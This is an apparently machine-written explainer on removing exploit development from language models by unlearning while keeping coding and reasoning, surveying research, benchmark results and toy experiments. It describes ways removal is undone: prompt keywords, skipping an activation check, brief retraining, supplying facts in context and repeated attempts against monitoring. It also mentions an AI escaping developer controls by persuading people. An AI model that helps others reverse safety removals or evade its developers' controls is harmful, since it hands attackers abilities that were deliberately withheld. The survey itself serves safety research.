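# Removing a composite skill from a language model without removing the abilities it is built from

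## What a composite skill is and what it means to remove one

A composite skill is the ability to do a task whose steps draw on several other abilities, called component abilities. Writing malware is one example, and exploit development, which means turning a software flaw into a working attack, is another. Both draw on component abilities such as reading code, planning and knowing how an operating system behaves, each of which is also useful in ordinary work. Large language models tend to acquire composite skills and their components together. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that systems that write functional code also help create malware. To offer a model that writes functional code but doesn't help create malware, a developer would have to remove the composite skill and leave its components intact.

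### Where a model's abilities come from

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights when the network gets one wrong. In the first of two broad phases, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and programming. The second phase, post-training, includes fine-tuning and uses smaller, more deliberately chosen material, such as instructions with good answers, math problems, coding tasks and requests the model should refuse. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time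 of use, and less from model size alone. A skill may therefore come partly from pretraining and partly from post-training.

A language model's knowledge is spread across many weights, and no skill is installed as a separate part. This is why the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes specific information as hard to modify or remove after training. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), a paper on making removal harder to reverse, lists hacking and manipulation among the dangerous skills that models can pick up in pretraining, before anyone tries to teach them a task.

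### Unlearning, forget sets and retain sets

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some knowledge or ability. The idea comes from data deletion. If a person has a legal right to have their data erased, a company may have to erase its effect on a model as well as the file itself. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the strict definition that grew out of this. Let D be the training data and F the part that has to go, the forget set. Everything else, D without F, is the retain set R. The ideal result is the model that the developer would have got by training from scratch on R. Training involves chance, so this ideal is a distribution over possible models. Exact unlearning produces the same distribution. Approximate unlearning comes within a stated tolerance of it:

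distance(unlearned model, model retrained on R) ≤ τ

The distance may compare weights or behavior, and several measures are reasonable. The baseline never changes: it is always the retrained model.

Much of the research on dangerous abilities uses "unlearning" more loosely. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) applies it to any later intervention meant to remove knowledge, capabilities or behaviors. In this wider usage, the forget set and retain set contain examples of the skills to be removed and kept, which need not be documents the model learned from. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) use short Python exercises to represent coding and grade-school word problems to represent math, then try to remove one skill and keep the other.

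Yoon and colleagues object to the looser use of "unlearning" because a paper can suggest that it meets the strict guarantee while measuring only whether the model stops answering. They would call much of this work suppression, editing or alignment. They accept "unlearning" with a qualifier if each claim comes with its own guarantee and baseline. The wider sense suits composite skills because the developer wants to remove an ability, whatever data it came from. Even in that sense, a claim of unlearning needs more evidence than the model no longer answering.

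In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers usually reduce a request to forget something abstract, such as a capability, to a list of sample texts. They add that these texts contain many words unrelated to the target, and that simple methods which train the model against the whole text often impair its general ability. A record of someone developing an exploit would be an extreme case, since most of it would be reading code, running programs and fixing mistakes. A forget set of such records would contain much of what the retain set is meant to protect.

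### Why a skill is harder to point at than a fact

Facts often have identifiable sources in the training data. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the sources of both facts and skills in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 math questions, then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence, an estimate of how much the probability of the model's answer would change if a document counted for more or less in training.

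The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For math questions it almost never did, even when the sampled documents contained it. The influential documents for math tended to show a method, such as a formula or code for calculating a slope, and a document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others. Code was heavily overrepresented among the documents with the strongest positive and negative influence on math.

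The math was simple (two-step arithmetic, slopes, linear equations), and influence scores rest on several approximations. The sample also held only about 2.5 billion tokens, or word pieces, so it may not have included the source documents for some of the facts. But the contrast between facts and methods is large, and it matters for removal. A developer who wants to delete a fact can at least look for the pages that state it, whereas the sources of a method are scattered across documents about other things, from which the model also learns abilities worth keeping.

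*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty as a progression. Single training examples are comparatively easy to trace. General knowledge may come from many documents, and some knowledge is safe or dangerous depending on who uses it. The progression ends with capabilities that arise when several basic competencies combine and that have no discrete set of examples behind them. Exploit development is one of these capabilities, but it also needs things beyond its components, such as special knowledge or practice at joining the steps, and a developer may well be able to find the sources of some of these.

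### Derived capabilities

Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for a competence that plausibly results from training on the forget set and extends beyond the examples in it. Their main case concerns reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's math traces without permission, the model gets better at math in general, and the company later has to make it unlearn the traces. A model that refuses the original questions would pass the usual test, but it might still use the ability it gained from the traces to solve hard problems it had never seen. Under the strict definition, that improvement must also be removed, to the extent that a model retrained without the traces would lack it.

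To remove a composite skill, a developer starts instead from an ability and looks for the data behind it. Success at deleting data does not guarantee success at removing a skill, or vice versa. If the ability to carry out attacks comes mostly from ordinary code and general reasoning practice, a model retrained without any documents about attacks might still have it. An unlearned model that matched the retrained one perfectly would then count as exact unlearning, even with the dangerous skill intact. Yoon and colleagues accept a parallel consequence for facts, that a correctly unlearned model should still be able to give information that appears elsewhere in the permitted data.

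### Exploit development, stage by stage

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program that uses it. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit happens in stages, each of which requires an ability that has many legitimate uses.

| Stage | What it takes | Ordinary work that uses the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Following what an unfamiliar program does | Maintenance, code review, debugging |
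| Noticing a flaw | Seeing where the program could go wrong | Security audits, bug reports, patching |
| Reasoning about behavior | Predicting what the program does in unusual conditions | Debugging, designing tests |
| Writing and testing a program | Producing code, running it, revising it | Software development, checking that a patch works |

A programmer who writes a patch goes through nearly the same steps as an attacker and differs only in what they finally build. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from the security team at the AI company Anthropic, reports something similar for the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. In a typical attempt to find vulnerabilities, the model read the code, identified a possible flaw, ran the program to check, and repeated this until it could report a flaw or report none. The team says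 that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to develop exploits, and that the ability followed from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. This is a developer's description of its own training, and the absence of explicit training does not rule out that the model learned from text about security.

Tests show that a model can complete the early stages of exploit development without being able to complete the later ones. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, report results on ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd that divides exploit development into 16 capabilities and checks each one automatically. Every model in the comparison could trigger the flaws it was given. On the standard setup, only Mythos Preview went on to run code of its own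 choosing inside the target program, which it did for 21 of 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues stress that showing a bug can be reproduced falls well short of an attack that could do harm.

That gap helps anyone removing the skill decide where it begins. Defenders often reproduce flaws to convince a maintainer that a bug is real or to confirm that a patch has closed it, so a developer could reasonably leave this ability in place and remove only the ability to produce a working attack.

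### What successful removal requires

Removing exploit development while keeping what it draws on sets four requirements.

1. The composite task fails: the model no longer produces working exploits.
2. Every component ability stays at its former level.
3. Sibling tasks, which use the same components for other ends, still succeed. Patching is the obvious one.
4. The skill does not return through reasoning, through material in the model's context, or through a little further training.

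Collateral damage is the loss of performance on abilities that were meant to stay. Researchers often check for it with general exams, such as multiple-choice questions across school and university subjects. Component abilities need their own tests, because a model could keep its score in history and chemistry while getting worse at following a long program. *Reveal and Release* (2025) comes closer to testing this kind of damage. It tried to remove coding ability and used math problems as the retain set, because earlier work had found overlapping neurons for the two and math was therefore likely to suffer. The share of programming problems solved on the first attempt fell to zero on the harder of two tests, while the model kept its ability to solve math problems. Coding was the whole target in that study, but it is one of the abilities to keep when removing exploit development.

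A model can also pass the component tests and still get worse at a sibling task. It might read and write code as well as before but no longer look for flaws. Barez and colleagues warn that removing a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities might leave a model unable to recognize and avoid similar ones. They did not measure this effect, but the possibility is a good reason to test patching directly.

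A removed skill can return in two ways. In recomposition, the model performs the skill by combining abilities it has kept, with no change to its weights. It may do so by reasoning at length or by using its context, which is everything it can read while it answers: the prompt, supplied documents, tool outputs and its own earlier text. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that rebuilds security exploits from basic programming concepts. In relearning, further training restores the skill. Any capable model can presumably learn exploit development with enough training, even one that never had the skill, so relearning alone is little evidence that removal failed. It matters more how much data and computation the relearning takes. Yoon and colleagues recommend comparing recovery with a model trained without the forget set, and the same comparison works here. If the treated model recovers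 the skill much faster than a model that never had it can learn it, much of the skill was still there.

### How a model can fail the task and keep the skill

A drop in the score on the composite task is the easiest result to obtain and the one that papers most often report, but a model that is too damaged to write any program, or that simply declines to, would also score lower. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) documents both kinds of failure across six methods, three models and three benchmarks. Emphasizing keywords in the prompt recovered some of the supposedly forgotten knowledge without any change to the weights, while in other cases general performance collapsed.

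The more successful of two methods from Li and colleagues scores well without removing the skill from the model. They run the model on the forget set and record the activity of the units in one layer. The average and standard deviation of each unit's activity define a box in a space with one dimension per unit. When a new request produces activity inside the box, the system stops the model and prints an error message instead of an answer. In most of their tests, performance on the target skill fell by over 80% relative to the original, while performance on other skills and general knowledge fell by less than 10%. These are strong results on the first two requirements, at least in the cases tested. But the weights are unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without the check gets the whole skill back. The method also depends on telling requests apart. Math and Python problems formed separate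 clusters in the model they examined, but a request to patch a flaw and a request to exploit it may produce much more similar activity.

Changing a model's weights does not show that a skill has been removed. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) describes a method that deletes the neurons that matter more for coding than for other text, but leaves open whether this removes knowledge of programming principles or only the ability to handle prompts in the usual format of coding questions. Testing with prompts in that format could not distinguish between the two.

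## The argument that a skill survives while its parts survive

A better method might avoid these failures, but there is also an argument that no method can succeed, because a model that keeps every component ability can always rebuild the composite skill. The argument has four premises.

1. Coverage: every step of the composite skill is an instance of some component ability.
2. Retention: the model keeps those abilities at full strength.
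3. Joining: the model can join abilities that it never practised together.
4. Reliability: the chain of steps is short enough, and each step reliable enough, for the model to complete it in the attempts available.

If all four hold, the model can still perform the skill. For instance, a model with the abilities needed for each stage of exploit development could work through the stages in the right order, even if its training never included an example of someone doing so.

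The conclusion follows from the premises, so a successful removal must make at least one of them false. This narrows a developer's problem to choosing which premise to make false and identifying the downsides of doing so.

How plausible the argument looks depends on how broadly one describes an ability. If "writing code" counts as a single ability, coverage is easy to accept, since an exploit is a piece of code. But retention is hard to establish, because a model could do as well as before on ordinary programming exercises but worse on the unusual programs that an exploit requires. If an ability is much narrower, such as writing a test for one function, retention is easy to check. But an exploit may then require some abilities that ordinary work never uses, in which case coverage fails. The argument needs a single description of the abilities that makes both premises true.

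### Who has argued for it

Barez and colleagues come closest to stating the whole argument. They argue that capabilities are spread more widely through a model's weights than facts are, and that a dangerous capability can form from pieces of knowledge that each seem harmless. They regard this as an inherent limitation of unlearning. They recommend that researchers look for cases where unlearning works for deleting data and that they develop other ways to control capabilities.

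The argument mostly supports coverage and joining. It includes no estimate of how often a model succeeds in combining harmless abilities into a dangerous one. That rate matters because a model that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts poses a much smaller risk than one that succeeds half the time.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about chemistry in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. High-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, so a developer who wanted to prevent this by deleting data would have to delete high-school chemistry. They think that would probably remove too much. In their simpler example, a model retrained without a particular phone number may still produce that number because it has learned the format from other phone numbers.

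They warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". They borrow a comparison from the computer scientist Ed Felten, that there is no simple or reliable way to stop a general-purpose computer from serving one particular purpose without giving up the flexibility that makes it useful. In their view, a model is useful because it can generalize, but this also means it can often behave much as before after a small, targeted change.

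The comparison with a computer works less well for reliability. A computer runs a valid program correctly however long it is, whereas a language model has some chance of going wrong at every step, so it is less likely to finish a long task than a short one. But Bogen and colleagues point out that the model may not have to perform the whole skill. Someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule might only need a model to explain the parts they don't understand, or to supply one missing detail that is harmless by itself. The person can then do some of the steps that the model no longer can.

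In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) consider whether unlearning could contribute to a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They focus on the risk that an AI system tries to get around its developer's controls. Some ways of doing this, such as persuading a person to help, need no special facts. Clymer and colleagues think it might be impossible to unlearn the skills involved without also damaging general reasoning.

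They say only that this might be true, and their example is persuasion, so it would be wrong to cite them for the view that exploit development is inseparable from programming. In the same discussion, they suggest that a model may be unable to carry out some cyberattacks without certain facts about the server's operating system, however capable it is otherwise.

### Giving up the parts, or the ability to join them

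The most direct way to avoid the argument's conclusion is to let the component abilities degrade, which often happens unintentionally. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this damage to overlap between harmful and harmless tasks. They share vocabulary, syntax and lines of reasoning, so an unconstrained update against one also affects the other through shared weights.

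*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) keeps one chosen domain and deliberately makes the model forget everything else, so the developer doesn't have to list the dangerous skills. Harmless abilities outside the domain suffer too, and the paper recommends the method for specialized applications rather than general assistants. The method would do little against exploit development if the domain to keep were programming. It also doesn't erase everything it suppresses. After further training on only 400 examples from a general dataset, attempts to get harmful output from the model succeeded about 40% of the time.

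Unlearning can also cause damage that few people would think to test for. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) collects questions that the original model answered well and that unlearned versions answered with garbled text, such as how to tell whether a mushroom is edible and how fat affects the flavor of food. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such failures are, but a developer who tested only programming and general exams could easily miss them.

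A developer could instead try to stop the model from combining its abilities in ways it hasn't practised, while leaving each ability intact. But any unusual programming task requires a model to combine things it knows in an order it may never have seen, so the resulting model would be of little use for new work. The developer would want a model that combines abilities freely in ordinary work but not in attacks. That would require something inside the model to differ between the two, which is again the problem of coverage.

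Joining might also be false of a weak model but true of a stronger one, so a developer who relied on it being false would have to check again with every new model.

### Skills that need special knowledge

Coverage is the claim that the skill needs nothing beyond its component abilities. If the claim is false, the skill also needs something else, called the remainder. A developer who can find the remainder can try to remove it and leave everything else alone.

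The simplest thing a composite skill can require beyond its component abilities is a fact. Bogen and colleagues mention that developers may be able to remove the molecular structure of the smallpox virus from the training data because it could be used for harm. General skill in biology can't replace such a fact, so a model that lacks the fact lacks part of what the composite skill requires. Clymer and colleagues propose erasing dangerous facts, continuing to check whether the model has relearned them, and erasing them again if it has.

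The cyberattack example is less promising. A system administrator needs to know about a server's operating system as much as an attacker does, so deleting that knowledge would harm ordinary work. Knowledge is a good target only if the dangerous skill requires it and it has little other use.

The knowledge left out of training also has to be something the model can't work out for itself. A developer could leave out lists of known vulnerabilities, but a model may be able to find flaws that aren't on any list. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview found flaws nobody had reported, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The model can't have read about those flaws in its training data. It may have learned from that data how such flaws tend to arise, but programmers need the same knowledge to avoid them.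 And if a fact is missing, a user may be able to paste it into the prompt.

### Skills that need practice at long chains

Someone can know how to do every step of a task and still fail at the task because they lose track of where they are or abandon a good approach too early. So a composite skill may also include practice at joining the steps, beyond the ability to do each one.

Cheng and colleagues give some reason to take this argument seriously. In internal tests of Mythos Preview, they were most concerned that it could both turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine these into a complete chain.

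AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has also moved toward longer tasks. It began tracking cyber abilities in 2023 by questioning models in chat, then added self-contained hacking puzzles, and now simulates attacks with many steps. In 2026 it found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access. Two years earlier, the best available models could barely complete beginner tasks.

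These results don't show where the ability to complete a long chain comes from. If it comes from practice at attacks, coverage is false, and a developer can try to leave that practice out of training. But long programming projects also teach a model to keep track of a goal, recognize dead ends and decide what to try next. If that is enough to complete a long chain, managing a long task is one more component ability, and there is nothing extra to remove. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to develop exploits, which fits the second explanation better but doesn't prove it.

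A developer could test whether a composite skill requires something besides its steps by measuring how often the model succeeds at each step separately and multiplying the success rates. If the model completes the whole task much less often than the product predicts, it may be missing something besides the steps. The test isn't decisive, because a small mistake early on can make later steps harder. It would still be more informative than the score on the whole task, which is low whether the model can't do the steps or can't combine them.

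### Skills that differ only in purpose

Some composite skills leave nothing separate to remove, because attackers and defenders do the same thing for different reasons. For example, defenders may prove that a flaw is exploitable in order to fix it. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to search a program for vulnerabilities, a successful run ended with a bug report containing a proof-of-concept exploit (a program that demonstrates the attack) and the steps to reproduce it. The team wanted maintainers to fix the flaws, but someone who stole the report could use the same program to attack.

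It is hard to see what separate ability a developer could remove here. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. By that definition there is only one capability, since the work and the finished program are the same whoever asked for them. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for context-dependent unlearning, similarly defines a dual-use concept as a capability or idea that isn't harmful by itself and can serve good or bad ends. It excludes topics on which even a request for information may be risky, which are closer to the smallpox example. With proof of exploitability, the difference is in what the user intends to do, which changing the model's weights won't affect.

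Attackers also have to do things that defenders don't, such as reach someone else's machine and avoid notice. Those abilities may well be separable, and removing them could be worthwhile, but a model without them could still write exploits.

A more serious objection is that a developer could leave the model able to reproduce flaws, which is often all that defenders need, and remove only the ability to turn them into working exploits. Attackers' and defenders' tasks do differ at that point, but repair work would still suffer. Carlini and colleagues ranked the bugs and dealt with the most severe first to avoid flooding maintainers with reports. They judged one flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, not to be critical, partly because they thought it would be hard to exploit. A model with no knowledge of exploitation might find the same flaw but be unable to judge how urgent it was.

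A developer can also train the model to refuse requests that look malicious. But refusal depends on attackers revealing what they want.

Training data can be divided no more cleanly, because if a composite skill is nothing more than its parts combined, any example that teaches it also teaches abilities used in legitimate work. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) excludes general capabilities from its definition of unlearning for a similar reason. They may arise from many different examples, with no natural subset to remove.

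Someone therefore has to make a policy decision about how much legitimate work to give up. Yoon and colleagues make this point about bomb-making, where a developer could block only step-by-step instructions or block broadly relevant chemistry as well. The alternative is to keep the ability and restrict who can use it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* proposes giving users different versions of a model according to trust and need.

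### How reliability multiplies

Even if coverage, retention and joining all hold, the model still has to get through the whole chain. Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that an attack takes twelve steps. Ten also occur in ordinary work, and two are specific to the attack. Let s be the model's chance of success at each shared step and r its chance at each special step. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack in one attempt is

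P = s¹⁰ × r²

If the attacker can make n attempts, and these are independent too, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

| Invented case | Each shared step | Each special step | One attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 95% | 54% | over 99.9% |
| After removal | 95% | 30% | 5% | 67% |
| After removal and later general progress | 99% | 60% | 33% | over 99.9% |

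Removal cuts the success rate of a single attempt by a factor of ten without harming the shared steps, which would probably satisfy a developer who tested the model once on each task. But someone who could make 20 attempts and tell which one had worked would still succeed about two times in three.

Without a way to test 20 candidate exploits, of which about one would work, the attacker could not pick out the working one. Testing is easy in exploit development because the attacker can run each candidate on their own machine and see whether it does what it should.

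An attacker could also make many more than 20 attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran their search for flaws in OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000. To keep the attacker's chance of success below 10% in the invented example, removal would have to cut the success rate on each special step to about 9% for 20 attempts and about 1.3% for 1,000.

General progress can then undo much of the work. If it lifts the shared steps to 99% and the special ones to 60%, a single attempt succeeds about 33% of the time. Most of that gain comes from the special steps. If they stayed at 30%, improving the shared steps would raise the success rate only from 5% to 8%. So a developer needs to know whether the special steps improve when the model gets better at everything else. If they do, they may not have been very distinct from the shared steps.

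Long chains can also make gradual progress look sudden. Carlini and colleagues tried to get Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times. A jump of this kind could come from a new, separable skill or from moderate improvement in all the component abilities. On a twelve-step chain, for example, raising the success rate at each step from 68% to 94% raises overall success from about 1% to about 48%.

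Assuming that attempts are independent is too simple, and can make the estimated chance of eventual success too high or too low. If an attack depends on a fact that the model has lost, the twentieth attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. In the extreme case, a 5% success rate would mean that the model could always exploit one target in twenty and never the other nineteen, so repeated attempts would not help. Removing special knowledge may therefore hold up better against a persistent attacker than removing practice, until someone supplies the missing fact.

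However, a model that can check its work along the way doesn't have to start again after each failure. With up to five tries, its chance of getting through each special step rises from 30% to 83%, and its chance of completing the attack in one run rises from 5% to 41%. Programmers can usually test a program as they write it, so this may be the more realistic case for exploit development.

### When a skill only has to become unreliable

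The four premises lead to the conclusion that the model can still perform the skill, but a developer may not need to disprove it. In the invented example, the treated model can still produce a working attack, but it needs about 19 attempts on average, compared with about two for the original model.

The critics of unlearning mostly accept that this could be worth having, but they object to treating unlearning as a complete solution. Bogen and colleagues grant that it may make some unsafe outputs less likely, and suggest that reasonable efforts may be enough in some legal settings even if the results are imperfect. Clymer and colleagues would combine erasing knowledge with other arguments for safety, and Barez and colleagues see unlearning as one part of a broader framework.

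Some researchers who develop removal methods agree. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to concentrate unwanted knowledge in particular weights during training so that a developer can delete it afterward, and presents the method as one of several layers of defense. The experiments removed Spanish and biology from fairly small models, so they don't show what the method would do to an attack skill.

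Making an attack take ten times as much effort might discourage an amateur but make little difference to a government. The protection also depends on whether failures have consequences. Someone developing an exploit on their own copy of a program can easily check each attempt and fail a hundred times without anyone noticing, but every mistake in a live network risks discovery. The same loss of reliability should therefore provide more protection against multi-stage network attacks than against exploit development.

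Other safeguards can limit the number of attempts. Suppose a company monitors the use of its model and cuts off anyone who has made three attempts at an attack. With the original model in the example, such a user would still succeed 90% of the time, so monitoring alone would do little. With the treated model, the user would succeed 15% of the time, but this would rise to 69% after the general progress in the table, so the company would have to measure the skill again each time the model improved. Nobody could cut off attackers who had their own copy of the weights.

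## Whether networks store a skill apart from its parts

To keep a skill from someone who has their own copy of a model, a developer has to remove it from the weights. The developer can do this without damaging other abilities if some of the weights are used only for that skill. If the same weights are also used for abilities such as patching and debugging, deleting them damages those abilities, and keeping them leaves part of the skill in place.

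A single unit, or neuron, in a neural network often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. Li and colleagues examined two neurons in Gemma-2b, a small Google model, that were highly active on programming keywords, operators and brackets, and found that both also responded to numbers. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, discuss one explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each feature as a pattern across many neurons, called a distributed representation. The activity of a layer with 1,000 neurons is a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space. A developer could try to erase a direction instead of a neuron, but at most 1,000 directions in that space can be at right angles to one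 another. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and erasing one feature weakens others.

Two abilities are entangled when they depend on the same weights or internal representations, so that changing one changes the other. This can happen because both abilities need the same step, as patching a vulnerability and exploiting it both require reading code, or because training placed unrelated computations in the same neurons. More training or a better method might separate unrelated computations, but a step that both abilities need can't be removed without losing both.

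### What entanglement costs

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, have long assumed that entanglement makes unlearning more damaging. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran what they describe as the first controlled test of this assumption. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. One was trained without a method that steers biology into a small reserved set of weights, one was trained with it throughout, and the other four were trained with it for the last 20% to 80% of training. The longer a model was trained with the method, the more its internal activity on biology articles differed from its activity on other articles.

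They then tried to unlearn biology with three standard methods. With two of the methods, at the same level of forgetting, the most disentangled models lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the most entangled model did. With the third, they lost about three quarters as much, and the margins of error overlapped. The data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so the difference must come from the models themselves, although the special training may have changed more than their entanglement.

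Unlearning damaged medicine, chemistry and earth science more than distant subjects. These three are the closest to biology, and the unlearning methods were given no examples of them to preserve. Patching is at least as close to exploit development as these subjects are to biology, so a developer would need to include examples of patching in the retain set.

Biology is a body of knowledge, though, and the experiment didn't test abilities that are parts of other abilities. Artificial tasks are better for studying those because researchers can decide exactly which abilities each task combines.

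### A composite task made of bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. It equals the exclusive-or (⊕) of all the bits. The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Michaud and colleagues built a family of tasks from parity, called compositional multitask sparse parity.

Each input has control bits, which select the task, and task bits, which contain the data. Each control bit has a fixed set of positions among the task bits, and no two sets overlap. If one control bit is on, the task is atomic, and the label is the parity of the bits at that control bit's positions. If several are on, the task is composite, and the label is the parity of the bits at all their positions. The network is trained only on inputs and labels, so it has to learn which positions determine the label.

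Suppose that the task bits are 101100110 and that there are three control bits, A, B and C.

| Control bits on | Positions that count | Bits at those positions | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5, 8 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| B | 2, 4, 9 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| C | 3, 6, 7 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1, 5, 8, 2, 4, 9 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| A, B and C | all nine | five 1s and four 0s | 1 |

The composite label is the exclusive-or of the three atomic labels, 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 1. This rule holds for any task bits because the sets don't overlap. A network that can compute the atomic labels therefore only needs a way to combine them to get the composite label.

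An earlier version of the problem had no composite tasks. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) represents each skill in that version as a function that equals zero whenever the input calls for a different skill. In the paper's mathematical model, progress on one skill doesn't affect the others. If real skills were independent in this way, removing one would be much easier.

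### Learning the whole with and without its parts

Michaud and colleagues used four atomic tasks, each depending on four of 64 task bits, and a composite of all four, which depends on 16 of those bits. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons each. When the training data contained all five tasks in equal shares, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite within 2 billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite, none of 40 networks learned it within 2 billion examples.

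There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, and a guess that gets 15 of them right predicts the label no better than a coin toss, so the network can't learn from near misses. There are only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that knows the atomic tasks could compute four labels in its first hidden layer and combine them in the next, which reduces a 16-bit problem to a four-bit one. Michaud and colleagues propose this explanation, and results from shallower networks support it. With one hidden layer instead of two, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite, and they took longer. But these networks still did better than networks that saw only the composite, so some of the benefit of atomic examples must come from something else.

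The result is discouraging for removal, since a network that lost the composite but kept the atomic tasks could probably relearn the composite from far fewer examples than a network starting from nothing. The experiment doesn't measure this directly, because every network learned from scratch. Michaud and colleagues also call the task fairly contrived and note that many real skills don't require such broad training.

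But the same experiment counts against the premise that a model can combine abilities it never practised together. The networks learned the atomic tasks before the composite, so for part of their training they could do every atomic task but not the composite, even though every batch included composite examples. However, these networks have to answer in a single pass. A language model that can write down intermediate results could solve the atomic tasks one at a time and then combine the answers.

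### Cutting out a skill tree

To find out whether networks keep skills in separate places, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two skill trees. Each tree consisted of three atomic tasks and their composite, and the trees had no atomic task in common. The researchers then tried to keep one composite and destroy the other by pruning, which means deleting neurons. They gave each neuron g a score based on the composite they wanted to keep:

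score of g = | average error without g − average error with g |

The researchers deleted neurons in order, starting with the lowest score. Accuracy on the kept composite fell quickly, although the deletions would have destroyed only the other tree if each tree had its own neurons. Some neurons had high scores for most tasks in both trees.

After fairly heavy pruning, another 1,000 steps of training on the kept composite restored its accuracy. That is too little training to learn the composite from nothing, so part of the original mechanism must have survived. A little retraining often recovered some of the unwanted composite too, even after as much pruning as the kept one could tolerate. The outcome depended on the network's size and random starting weights. In some networks the unwanted composite did not come back, while in others the two trees were too entangled for pruning to separate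 them.

This entanglement is surprising because the trees use different control bits and different task bits, so neither depends on the other's computations. Finding two skills in the same neurons therefore doesn't prove that one depends on the other.

Michaud and colleagues were able to separate them with more training. They gave the networks another 10,000 steps on the kept composite alone, with an added penalty called the group lasso:

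penalty = λ × Σ √(sum of the squares of a neuron's weights)

The large sum runs over all neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty tends to shrink whole neurons to zero unless they help with the kept task. Afterward, the researchers could prune more heavily without losing the kept composite, and retraining no longer recovered the other composite at any level of pruning.

At least in small networks, a developer can sometimes undo entanglement between unrelated skills. But the unlearned tree shared no atomic tasks with the retained one, so the experiment doesn't test whether a composite can be removed without its parts. The extra training also protected only the retained composite, so a developer who used it on a general model would have to include examples of everything worth keeping.

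### Looking for Python in a language model

Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion weights, while trying to preserve its ability to predict Python code. They deleted either the components that seemed least important for Python or components chosen at random. Targeted pruning did less damage at first, but the difference disappeared after enough retraining on Python. In one comparison, the randomly pruned version had a prediction error of 1.301 at the point in retraining when the targeted version had returned to the original model's error of about 1.3.

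This suggests that no compact group of neurons contains the model's Python ability, or at least none that could be found using the scores. The scores estimated the effect of deleting each component, because deleting every one in turn would have taken too much computation. For neurons, the estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the true effects on a logarithmic scale. Michaud and colleagues also deleted dimensions of the channel that carries information between layers, and for those the correlation was just 0.05. Poor targeting may therefore explain part of the result. They didn't measure which other abilities the pruned models had lost.

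### Taking coding out of language models

Several methods aim to remove coding as a whole from a language model, and their headline results look much cleaner.

| Method and model | What it changes | Effect on coding | Effect on what was kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective pruning, OPT-6.7B | Deletes neurons | Accuracy at predicting code falls by about 80% | Accuracy on general text falls by about 20% |
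| Key Space Detection, Llama-3-70B | Blocks requests | 61.1% of problems solved, then 0.5% | General exam score goes from 64.9% to 64.8% |
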